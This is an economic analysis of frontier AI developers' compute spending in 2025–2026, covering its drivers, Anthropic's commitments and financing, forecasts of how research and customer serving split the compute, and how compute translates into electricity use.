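But this is an outsider's inference, and other explanations remain plausible. A shortage of training data would have kept even a company without rivals from training a larger model. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, which matters to a company with hundreds of millions of free users. Epoch AI gives the serving cost less weight because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it, meaning trained a small model to imitate it. That reply is not very convincing, because OpenAI would have had to train the large model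 first, and Epoch AI itself argues that there wasn't time.

### Did Anthropic's compute follow its revenue?

Anthropic is the best case for the demand explanation because its prospectus shows how its revenue and compute grew together. The revenue figures below come from *AI* (Parekh, 2026), and the 2025 compute figures are calculated from ratios and growth rates in the same source. The 2023 compute figure comes from *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

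| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | $0.09 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $376 million | $944 million | $0.40 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $790 million | $1.4 billion | $0.56 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |

In 2023 Anthropic spent more than ten times its revenue on compute, so existing demand can't explain the spending. Investors were paying for compute in the hope of future customers. If demand drove the spending, it must have been expected demand, which is much harder to test separately from rivalry because a company that expects to win a race also expects the winner's revenue.

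By 2026 the order had reversed. Revenue in the second quarter was almost 15 times what it had been a year earlier, while compute spending was four times as high. You also finds that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. The demand explanation predicts this difference, because Anthropic's revenue was growing exceptionally fast.

Anthropic's use of the extra compute fits that explanation less well. Kahn reports that serving tokens to customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, up 135% from a year earlier. That is 15% of revenue, which matches the 85% margin that Palazzolo reported, but only 27% of the $8.945 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in those six months. Total compute spending rose by about $6.6 billion from the first half of 2025, and the cost of serving customers rose by about $1.4 billion.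 On these figures, only a fifth of the increase went to serving customers.

The other four-fifths would have gone mainly to research, though some may have gone to free users and Anthropic's own staff. This calculation is uncertain because Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure, which is more than the company's whole compute bill, so at least one of the categories must include other costs. If the $2.4 billion is about right, Anthropic paid for most of its new compute with revenue from growing customer demand but used most of that compute for other purposes.

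### The shortage of 2026

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $30 billion in roughly the first quarter of 2026, and the company ran short of chips. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) describes the shortage as worst during the morning in the United States and the afternoon in Europe, when customers in both places are at work. Anthropic began counting usage between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time more heavily against subscribers' limits. Across the industry, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% that year by May, according to Epoch AI, which thinks Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause.

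Higher prices show that buyers wanted more chips than were available, but not why, because a rush to train new models would raise prices just as a rush of customers would. Usage limits are more informative because they show that paying customers wanted more than the company would sell them. But the limits also depend on how many chips the company reserves for research.

With a fixed number of chips, a developer can serve more customers only by doing less research. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says a developer can avoid cutting research by limiting usage, delaying new customers, or buying scarce and probably expensive compute elsewhere. Customers who are turned away may go to a competitor, but a developer that neglects research may have a worse model to sell next year.

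Anthropic reduced the conflict between training and serving customers by scheduling training outside peak hours, according to a source cited by Axios. Suppose customers need 100 units of compute for six hours a day and 40 units for the other 18. A developer that buys enough chips for the peak will use only 55% of its chip-hours to serve customers. The other 45% can go to research at almost no extra cost apart from electricity. Some of Anthropic's large research share may therefore be a by-product of buying enough chips to meet peak demand.

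In May 2026, Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX. On the day it announced the deal, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding product, Claude Code, removed the peak-hour reduction for individual subscribers, and raised the limits for developers who use its Opus models. This is the best-documented example of how a frontier developer used extra compute during a shortage, and the visible part of that compute went to customers. The new chips may also have freed older ones for research, but nobody outside Anthropic could see whether they did.

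The price suggests that Anthropic needed the capacity badly. It agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. If the payment covered only Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 per H100e-hour, about four times Epoch AI's guess for the cloud capacity Meta rented in 2025. The actual price is lower by an unknown amount because the payment also covers part of Colossus 2. Amodei's caution probably made this capacity more expensive, though it had saved Anthropic from paying for idle chips in 2025.

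Capacity may also have affected which products Anthropic released. OpenAI's memo cited analyst Ben Thompson's suggestion that Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected partners because it lacked the compute to serve everyone. Anthropic said it limited access because the model could find and exploit security flaws. Both explanations could be true, but OpenAI had an obvious interest in promoting the one less flattering to its competitor.

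### Cloud customers who are also rivals

Large technology companies often raise their spending plans at about the same time. Between January and July 2026, Amazon, Google and Meta each raised their planned capital expenditure for the year by 10 or 11%, judging by the midpoints of the figures that Fitzgerald (2026) compiled in *Follow the CAPEX*. Rivalry could explain these similar increases, but so could rising demand or higher equipment prices at all three companies. Announcements made on the same day may also have a cause other than rivalry. Sherwood News' *A tale of two capex increases* describes how Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta raised their plans on the same day in April, when both reported their quarterly results.

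Google has a strong case that it added capacity to meet demand. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company had been "supply-constrained" even as it added capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that Google Cloud's backlog of orders grew by more than $100 billion in a few months, from $155 billion in the third quarter of 2025. In April, Pichai said that paid monthly users of Gemini Enterprise had grown 40% in a quarter, according to Fortune (2026).

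But some of Google's customers are competing AI developers. Anthropic has committed about $115 billion to Google Cloud, according to Parekh. If Anthropic buys some of that compute to keep up with OpenAI, the spending still appears in Google's accounts as customer demand. We therefore can't use cloud companies' capital spending to determine how much of the buildout comes from people using AI and how much from developers trying to beat each other.

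### Recruits, headlines and national projects

Prestige is the hardest of the three motives to find evidence for, partly because developers don't admit to it. Amodei came close to accusing his competitors of it when he said, "They're just doing stuff because it sounds cool." He was defending his company's lower spending and offered no evidence.

Meta's 2025 recruitment campaign is a more concrete example. Epoch AI recounts that Zuckerberg hand-delivered soup to top researchers, offered them enormous pay, and promised that Meta's new laboratory would have "industry-leading levels of compute". Particle.news' *Zuckerberg Says AI Bubble Is Possible, Defends Massive Spend to Win Superintelligence* reports that Meta planned a small laboratory that prioritized compute per researcher.

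A company can have the most compute per researcher without having the most compute in total. To use invented staff numbers, a laboratory with one million H100e and 100 researchers has 10,000 H100e per researcher, while one with 1.7 million H100e and 1,000 researchers has 1,700. Meta could therefore offer the most compute per researcher while having less compute than OpenAI.

Researchers want compute because it lets them run more experiments, so Meta may have promised it as a form of pay rather than for prestige. If the promise attracted people who built better products, it earned Meta money. Compute per researcher would be prestige spending only if Meta kept buying more after the extra experiments had stopped being worth their cost, and outsiders can't tell whether it did.

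Meta describes its spending differently to investors. In October 2026 it told them that its AI agent, Muse, took a great deal of compute to run but would become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and profitable once its revenue had grown. Investors were not entirely persuaded. Meta's shares fell sharply that month after apparently strong results, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026).

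Shareholders can restrain prestige spending only if they have enough votes. At Anthropic, a company controlled by the co-founders will hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote after the listing, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This arrangement would allow spending on prestige, but it does not show that any has occurred.

Developers also publicise the size of their clusters. Altman announced in 2025 that OpenAI would have "well over 1 million GPUs" running by the end of the year. Epoch AI pointed out that the total probably mixed old chips with much faster new ones. The count was therefore more useful as publicity than as a measure of computing power, but publicity can still be profitable if it attracts investors, customers and staff.

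Governments have their own reasons to want large AI sites. President Trump announced OpenAI's Stargate programme at the White House in January 2025, which made a private construction plan look like a national project. But prestige was not enough to keep the UK Stargate site going. OpenAI paused it in 2026 because of high energy costs and regulatory obstacles, The Decoder reported.

That is evidence about OpenAI's motives, not the British government's. A government that wants prestige can increase compute by making it cheaper, for example with subsidies, faster permits or loan guarantees. Altman has discussed US loan guarantees for chip factories, according to PC Gamer. With enough such help, even a developer that cares only about profit would build more.

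### SpaceX rents out Colossus 1

Colossus 1 is a good candidate for an AI site built partly to impress people, but SpaceX rented all of it to Anthropic, whose AI Elon Musk had called "misanthropic and evil" earlier in 2026. A company that cared mainly about prestige, or about hurting a rival, would have kept the site for itself.

SpaceX gave up less than it seems by renting out Colossus 1. Musk said that the company had already moved its training to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison, confirms that it was training its next model, Grok 5, there. Colossus 1 also may not have been very useful for training. A Bloomberg report cited in Constantin (2026), *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, attributes the rental to delays in connecting it to SpaceX's other data centres and to mismatched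 chips. Alderson adds that the rent would improve SpaceX's accounts just before it sold shares to the public.

*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) also reports that either side could end the original contract with 90 days' notice, and that Musk wrote, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's". A developer that expected to need the chips again for its own models would ask for a short term.

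By October the arrangement looked much less temporary. Anthropic had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, and neither side could give notice before January 2027. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google was also paying about $800 million a month. Together, these rents would come to nearly $47 billion a year. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they already made up more than half of SpaceX's revenue in November, and that Musk had sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine.

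The New York Times reported that Musk told his staff that SpaceX was falling behind in AI and that how much each chip earns matters more than benchmark scores. The report relies on three unnamed people, but Musk's remarks deserve more weight than most executives' statements because he was speaking to employees and admitting something embarrassing.

The rental is strong evidence that SpaceX, at least, will give up prestige for enough money. It is weaker evidence against rivalry as a driver of compute decisions, because contest theory predicts that the weakest competitors will be the most willing to rent out their chips. SpaceX had the least compute of the five developers at the end of 2025, and Musk thought it was losing ground, so OpenAI or Anthropic might refuse the same offer.

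### Why the motives are hard to separate

Rivalry is hard to separate from revenue as a motive for compute decisions. Being ahead brings in customers, whose payments fund the compute that keeps a developer ahead. When a rival releases a better model, a developer loses users, so it may be responding to both the rival and the change in its own revenue. Prestige is even harder to isolate, because we would have to know how much profit leading brings before we could measure any value a developer places on leading beyond that profit.

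Under long contracts, the capacity a developer receives this year reflects what it believed about its customers and rivals when it signed. Comparing this year's compute with this year's revenue can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about why the developer bought the capacity.

Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 shows both problems. Revenue growth slowed from 147% in the second quarter to about 45%, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI and others. Yet between June and October it raised its planned payments to SpaceX by about 150%, and around the end of September it began signing the $125.2 billion of leases for Anthropic Direct. If rivalry drives compute decisions, we would expect a developer to buy more when its growth slows and a rival gains ground. But revenue growing 45% a quarter would more than quadruple in a year, which could justify the purchases without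 any rival. Anthropic had probably also started negotiating the leases before it knew how the quarter would go.

Laboratory experiments such as Kassab and Xie's avoid these problems because the researchers control the rules and the prize. The nearest substitute in the market is an event that changes one developer's compute for reasons unrelated to demand for another's products. The Colossus 1 rental is a promising example. It gave Anthropic about 300,000 H100e within roughly two months, and SpaceX's troubles with the site had nothing to do with demand for ChatGPT. If OpenAI ordered more compute in the following months than its revenue and earlier plans would predict, that would be much better evidence of rivalry than anything in its memo.

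## Forecasts of total compute and of how it will be divided

A forecaster can extend a trend in compute without knowing whether rivalry, revenue or prestige drives it, as long as the same causes persist. The leading developers' total compute has grown steadily enough to forecast this way, although growth must eventually slow because chips, money and electricity are limited. The split between research and other uses has shown no such steady trend. Research took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and half in 2025, so a forecast of the split depends much more on argument than on extrapolation.

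### Capacity in 2026 and 2027

OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and chips delivered about a third more computing power per watt each year. As a result, Epoch AI estimates, OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025.

Anthropic has not disclosed a comparable series. The investment research firm 22V Research (2026) estimated from Anthropic's compute deals that it had 2 GW of capacity at the start of 2026, well above the 1.4 GW in OpenAI's memo.

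| Developer and date | Power capacity | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2023 | 0.2 GW | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | 0.6 GW | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.9 GW | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, end of 2026 | 5–6 GW | Outside forecasts |
| OpenAI, 2027 | "Low double-digit" GW | OpenAI's internal forecast |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1.4 GW | OpenAI's memo |
| Anthropic, end of 2026 | 5–6 GW | Outside forecasts |
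| Anthropic, end of the decade | Over 30 GW | 22V Research |

Epoch AI points out that if "low double-digit" means 12 GW at the end of 2027, OpenAI's capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, only a little slower than before.

OpenAI's plan to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026 gives a rough check on the 5–6 GW figure. In 2025 it spent $16.3 billion while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 GW, which works out to about $13 billion per gigawatt per year. At that price, $50 billion pays for an average of 3.8 GW over the year. To average that while growing steadily from 1.9 GW, OpenAI would have to reach about 5.8 GW by the end of the year.

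At the same price, Anthropic's $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 would have paid for about 3 GW. You estimates that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If Anthropic's spending keeps growing at that rate, it will have about 5 GW by the end of December. It may have less, because it spent some of the $9.9 billion on short-term compute at higher prices.

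These growth rates can't last. If OpenAI's capacity kept tripling every year, it would need about 460 GW by the end of 2030. Even 22V Research's optimistic path for Anthropic, from 2 GW to 30 GW in five years, would multiply its capacity by only 1.7 each year.

### The headroom argument

Frontier developers can outgrow the world's supply of AI compute only while other users hold a share for them to take. Epoch AI calls this share headroom. It estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Suppose they had 20%, and their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples:

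share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

Their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. The result is sensitive to the two growth rates.

| Growth of the two developers | Growth of the world | Share doubles in | Share would reach 100% in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 3× a year | 2.4 years | 5.6 years |
| 4× a year | 2.5× a year | 1.5 years | 3.4 years |
| 3× a year | 2.5× a year | 3.8 years | 8.8 years |

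The world's total AI computing power now looks more likely to grow 2.5-fold a year than 3-fold. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. Sales growth may be slowing further, though Epoch AI cautions that this could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

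OpenAI and Anthropic would also reach their limit well before they had 100% of the world's compute, because Google, Meta and Chinese companies will keep many chips for their own use. If a third of the world's compute is never available to the two developers, the 5.6 years in the table become 4.2.

Once the two developers' share of the world's compute stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. For it to keep quadrupling every year, the whole industry would have to quadruple its output every year. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so investment would have to roughly triple annually, from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $29 trillion in 2030, or around a quarter of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

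Growth could instead be slower, though it would still be fast for a while. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, roughly 13 million of them that year. If they sold another 13 million every year, the world's stock would grow by 67% in 2026 and 40% in 2027.

The argument's weakest assumption is that growth in the world's compute doesn't depend on the two developers. Their contracts pay for much of the new capacity, so when their compute grows faster, the world's does too. Epoch AI allows for this and leaves open whether the chip and cloud industries can keep up.

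If chip supply had little room to grow, competition between developers would mostly raise chip prices. Their spending would overstate how much extra computing and electricity use the competition was causing.

### What Anthropic's commitments tell a forecaster

Anthropic's prospectus gives the most detailed account of the compute a developer has already ordered. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the amendment of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Totals in press reports on the October version ranged from $567 billion to about $800 billion, partly because some left out leases.

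| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The commitments are most useful for forecasting the coming year. Anthropic has committed to spend $70.7 billion in the four quarters after September 2026, which would require its compute spending to grow by a factor of about 2.4 a year. If spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would total about $101 billion over the same period, so Anthropic has already committed to about 70% of what the trend predicts. The later rows are much less useful for estimating growth, because Anthropic will sign more contracts before then.

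Some of Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers are firmer than others. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and will owe the difference if it spends less. It must also spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033, but it can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. The SpaceX deals, which Forlini puts at up to $120.5 billion through 2029, are less binding because either side can give notice from January 2027.

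A firm contract doesn't guarantee that capacity will arrive on time. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late, Sean reports. Delays in connecting sites to the grid could also make capacity late.

Announced gigawatts are a worse guide to future compute than contracted dollars. Anthropic described its Amazon deal as securing "up to 5GW" of new capacity. The deal's $110 billion minimum spend averages $11 billion a year, which would pay for less than 1 GW at OpenAI's 2025 price. Amazon's own chips are probably cheaper, but not five times cheaper. Anthropic may well use all 5 GW, but it hasn't promised to pay for them. A sum of announcements, like 22V Research's, is therefore closer to a ceiling than a central forecast.

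Anthropic's customers have promised to pay it far less than it has promised to pay others. Kahn reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come.

Anthropic can make the next year's payments even if growth stops. Sean counts $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, about twice what falls due by September 2027. The share sale described in Anthropic's November amendment would add $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, reports a third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion and attributes it largely to computing costs, but revenue that quarter exceeded the compute bill by about $7 billion. Much of the loss may be an accounting effect. Mowshowitz argues this about the first half of the year, when Anthropic's rising share price increased the recorded value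 of notes it had issued.

Amodei gave another reason to treat the commitments as a low estimate. According to EconoTimes, he said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. If that is still the policy, Anthropic will usually buy more than it has committed to. But he said this before Anthropic signed most of these contracts, and the company may have become more willing to take risks since.

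### Financing, packaging and memory

Cloud companies have so far paid for most new capacity out of their profits. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest of them will spend $770 billion on capital expenditure in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that by the third quarter of 2026 that spending was on course to exceed the cash their businesses generate. Further growth therefore depends increasingly on borrowing.

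Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's buildout, much of it before the company's revenue surged in 2026. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If they stop, the lenders can recover money from the hardware, and Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. Separately, lenders provided $15.2 billion for five data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity for computing equipment. Google supports that debt by partly guaranteeing the rent from Fluidstack, which will operate the sites for Anthropic.

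Investors charged 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom didn't guarantee, compared with 5.75% on most of the rest. The gap overstates the value of the guarantee, because the unguaranteed lenders also get repaid last. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

That seems right for the next year or so, but the evidence doesn't support it much beyond that. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW by the end of 2028. At the prices of these first deals, 20 GW would need about $900 billion of debt. If Broadcom guaranteed the same proportion, it could owe nearly $600 billion, compared with $29 billion on the first deal. A fall in demand for AI would also affect many of the guaranteed leases at once, just when the hardware was losing its resale value, and lenders would have to believe that the guarantors could survive that.

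Manufacturing may be the tighter limit. An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory, using a specialised process called advanced packaging. Epoch AI found that memory and packaging limited production in 2025, while factories could have made more processors. Memory's share of the cost of a chip's components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63%, according to *The finances of AI*. If developers spend more without easing these two bottlenecks, they will mostly pay more for the same chips.

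### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how much compute the leading company would have and how that company would use it. His totals have held up well.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million sold |
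| Leading company's average compute, 2025 | 1 million H100e | About 1.1 million (OpenAI) |
| Its compute cost, 2025 | $16 billion | $16.3 billion (OpenAI) |
| Its revenue, 2025 | $14 billion | $13.1 billion (OpenAI) |
| Its compute cost, 2026 | $40 billion | About $50 billion planned (OpenAI) |
| Its revenue, 2026 | $45 billion | $33.2 billion in nine months (Anthropic) |

The 2025 results are less impressive than they look because companies had already announced many of their spending plans by April. The two forecasts for 2026 were harder to make, and they look too low, since Anthropic needs only $12 billion in the fourth quarter to pass $45 billion. Dean expected the leading company to use about 10 GW by December 2027, which is close to OpenAI's forecast. He also correctly identified packaging and memory as the bottlenecks.

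Dean was much less confident about the split, which he called "a best guess not an informed forecast".

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
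| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

In late 2027, the company in the scenario has AI researchers that are better than human ones, and it is racing its rivals. It keeps its best models for internal use because they are worth more there than on sale. It spends only 6% of its compute on running the AI researchers, because they need experiments to learn from and adding researchers without adding experiments would help little. The share of compute that serves customers falls by more than half from 2024, but total compute grows so much that the amount serving them is still over 20 times larger than it was in 2024.

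Dean's forecast of the share of compute used to serve customers has been close for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. Dean expected the share to fall from 33% in 2024 to 30% in 2025 and 28% in 2026. At OpenAI, it rose from about 26% of spending in 2024 to 51% in 2025. At Anthropic, it seems to have fallen, because total compute spending grew much faster than the cost of serving customers. In the first half of 2026, serving tokens accounted for 27% of Anthropic's total compute expense, or about 20% if research computing cost the $9.7 billion that Kahn reports. The cost of serving tokens may leave out free users, so the true share could be higher.

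Dean's forecast for training runs looks wrong from the start. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, which leaves far more for experiments than Dean allowed, even though his training runs include models that OpenAI never released. His own example doesn't support 40% either. In it, 100,000 H100s work on pre-training for four months and on reinforcement learning for two and a half, which is only about 22% of a year's compute for a company with an average of 250,000 H100e. If experiments already took much more than 4% in 2024, reaching 35% in 2027 would be a smaller change than the table shows.

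### Token demand and supply

Dean forecasts that developers will move compute away from customers, but growth in demand puts pressure on them to give customers more. In an informal analysis for Epoch AI, summarised in *The Epoch Brief*, Emberson and Sevilla estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips could serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens is growing about tenfold.

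That gap can't last long. If a developer uses half of its compute for customers, its capacity to serve tokens grows 3.5-fold a year, and demand grows tenfold a year, customers would need all of its compute within about eight months. Before then, it would have to raise prices, limit usage, use less compute per token, or give up research.

Cheaper serving has already helped. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that capacity for running AI agents grew faster than Emberson and Sevilla's estimate for tokens in general. At 4.6-fold annual growth, the eight months become eleven.

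Revenue confirms that demand is growing very quickly. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. Anthropic's cost of serving tokens grew much more slowly than its revenue. In the first half of 2026, that cost was 2.35 times what it had been a year earlier, while revenue was 14 times as high. Each dollar Anthropic spent on serving brought in about six times as much revenue as a year earlier, presumably because it served tokens more efficiently and sold more expensive ones.

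Token use can therefore grow tenfold while the share of compute that serves customers falls. A forecaster who estimated chip needs directly from token demand would have badly overestimated Anthropic's inference costs in 2026.

Developers' public projections are mostly about total compute, but Anthropic has given two hints in its prospectus about how it will divide its compute. It wants to keep raising its revenue per dollar of compute, according to Forlini, and it expects revenue growth to slow, according to Kahn. If both happen, the growth of its compute spending would eventually have to slow too, and research is the easiest part to restrain because customers would not notice at once. But Mowshowitz considers the core of the prospectus to be Anthropic's plan to have AI speed up its research, which would need a great deal of research compute.

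### When AI does the research

Internal inference that helps develop the next model counts as research compute. As AI does more of the research, inference can therefore use most of the compute while the share that serves customers shrinks.

Dean's figures for late 2027 divide compute very differently by purpose than by type of calculation. By purpose, research takes 83% and customers 13%. By type of calculation, inference takes 45%, counting generating synthetic data, running AI researchers, serving customers and monitoring. Its share could be more than 60%, because training in that period is nearly all post-training, much of which is also inference.

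OpenAI has published some of the best evidence on internal use. Willison (2026) describes its chart of the median researcher's daily use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay. This value rose from near zero in February 2026 to about $50 in April, $150 in June and $600 in late August. Epoch AI estimates that it doubled roughly every month in the recent part of this period.

Even $600 a day is small compared with OpenAI's compute budget. If OpenAI had 1,000 researchers (an invented number) each spending that much every day, the total would be about $220 million a year, or 0.4% of $50 billion. But if spending doubled every month, it would reach the 4% that Dean expected for 2026 in a little over three months, around the beginning of December.

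The trend is a poor guide to spending much further ahead. A year of monthly doubling would bring spending to about $2.5 million per researcher per day, so growth has to slow. Spending has also grown in jumps. It was flat from June into July, then rose steeply. Willison guesses that the rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra, so some of the increase may reflect a more expensive model instead of more use. On the other hand, if a few researchers run far more agents than their colleagues, total spending would be much higher than the median suggests.

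When OpenAI has spare chips, customer prices overstate what the agents cost it. During a shortage, those prices are closer to the true cost, because OpenAI could have sold the same capacity to customers. Competition then affects the split most directly, since a developer that gives its researchers more agents may have to let a rival serve some of its customers.

Chips probably won't limit the number of AI researchers. *The finances of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using frontier models. In Dean's forecast, AI researchers at the leading company use about 1% of the world's compute. That share would be enough for 300,000 to 2 million of them, though Dean's own figure was 300,000 to 600,000. Any developer with that many agents would soon want more compute for the agents' experiments, so their effect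 on research compute is likely to be larger than the compute needed to run them.

### Three scenarios for the split

The ranges below are judgements about a leading US developer in late 2027. Compute is classified by purpose, so the research share includes internal inference for research.

| Scenario | Research share | What would cause it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers take over | 25–40% | Demand outruns gains in efficiency, and research brings smaller improvements | The cost of serving customers grows faster than total compute spending |
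| Roughly even | 40–65% | Returns to research and serving stay similar | The two grow at about the same rate |
| Research takes over | 65–85% | AI researchers make experiments much more productive | Total compute spending grows faster than the cost of serving customers, and developers delay releasing their best models |

OpenAI was in the middle range in 2025, and Anthropic seems to have been in the top range in the first half of 2026. A research share of 50 to 75% is a reasonable central forecast for both. It is higher than OpenAI's 2025 share because internal use of agents is growing quickly, and lower than Dean's 83% because his forecast depends on AI systems becoming better researchers than people in 2027. Even if they do, a developer that owes its suppliers large payments might hesitate to leave only 13% of its compute for the customers who fund those payments.

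The cost of serving customers, compared with total compute spending, is the most useful sign. Anthropic will have to publish accounts regularly once its shares are listed, although it could still classify free users and internal inference in different ways. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a more direct measure, and reports on how the company allocates compute and how much of its research AI performs. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

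A rising research share of compute could also mean that customers are leaving and the developer is using the idle chips for experiments. Rental prices and new contracts would help distinguish such a slump from a research boom. In a boom, prices would stay high because developers would keep bidding for chips, whereas in a slump prices would fall and developers would stop signing new contracts.

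## How compute becomes electricity use

Converting a forecast of compute into a forecast of electricity means adding the power used by servers, networks and cooling, and adjusting for the fact that chips rarely draw full power all year. A developer's total energy use depends far more on how much capacity it has than on how it divides that capacity between research and customers. The split mainly affects when and where the chips draw power, how suddenly their demand changes, and whether they can be paused.

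### From chips to terawatt-hours

The basic calculation is a chain of multiplications:

energy = chips × power per chip × power utilisation × hours × PUE

Power per chip has to include the chip's share of its server's power. An H100 alone is rated at 700 watts. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper Epoch AI prepared for the electricity industry's research institute, reports that a server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Networking and other computing equipment bring this to about 1,450 watts, by Epoch AI's estimates. Nvidia's newer GB200 takes about 2,090 watts on the same basis but has 2.5 times the 8-bit speed, so it needs about 830 watts per H100e.

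Power utilisation is the average power equipment draws as a share of its maximum. It is usually much higher than arithmetic utilisation, because a chip waiting for data still uses electricity. EPRI reports that large training runs typically achieve 30 to 40% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed, while AI servers draw around 70% of their rated power on average.

Multiplying by PUE then accounts for cooling, power conversion and the building's other needs. PUE is usually between 1.1 and 1.3 for modern AI data centres, so these needs add 10 to 30% to the electricity the computing equipment uses.

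Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, count training and inference chips separately:

computing energy = (Nₜ × Pₜ × uₜ × Hₜ) + (Nᵢ × Pᵢ × uᵢ × Hᵢ)

site energy = PUE × computing energy

N is the number of chips, P is the average power per chip in kilowatts, u is the utilisation, and H is the number of hours. The letter t stands for training and i for inference. The result is in kilowatt-hours.

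Chen and colleagues define u as the share of time a chip spends computing, but they also derive H from how much of the period the chip is in use. Using both subtracts idle time twice, so a chip that works 70% of the time is counted as working 49% of it. The equation also assigns no electricity to idle chips, which draw 20 to 25% of full power. Chen and colleagues suggest a utilisation of 0.2 to 0.4 for inference, but a chip that is busy 30% of the time and idles at 22.5% of full power would average about 46% of it. It is safer to set H to the 8,760 hours in a year and define u as average power divided by maximum power. Chen and colleagues also used a language model to extract the values for each site, so their inputs are less useful than their equation.

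OpenAI's figure of 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 already accounts for the number of chips and the power per chip, so only the later steps of the calculation remain.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full power all year | 1.9 GW × 8,760 hours | 16.6 TWh |
| 70% power utilisation | 16.6 TWh × 0.7 | 11.7 TWh |
| Cooling and other site needs, at a PUE of 1.2 | 11.7 TWh × 1.2 | 14.0 TWh |

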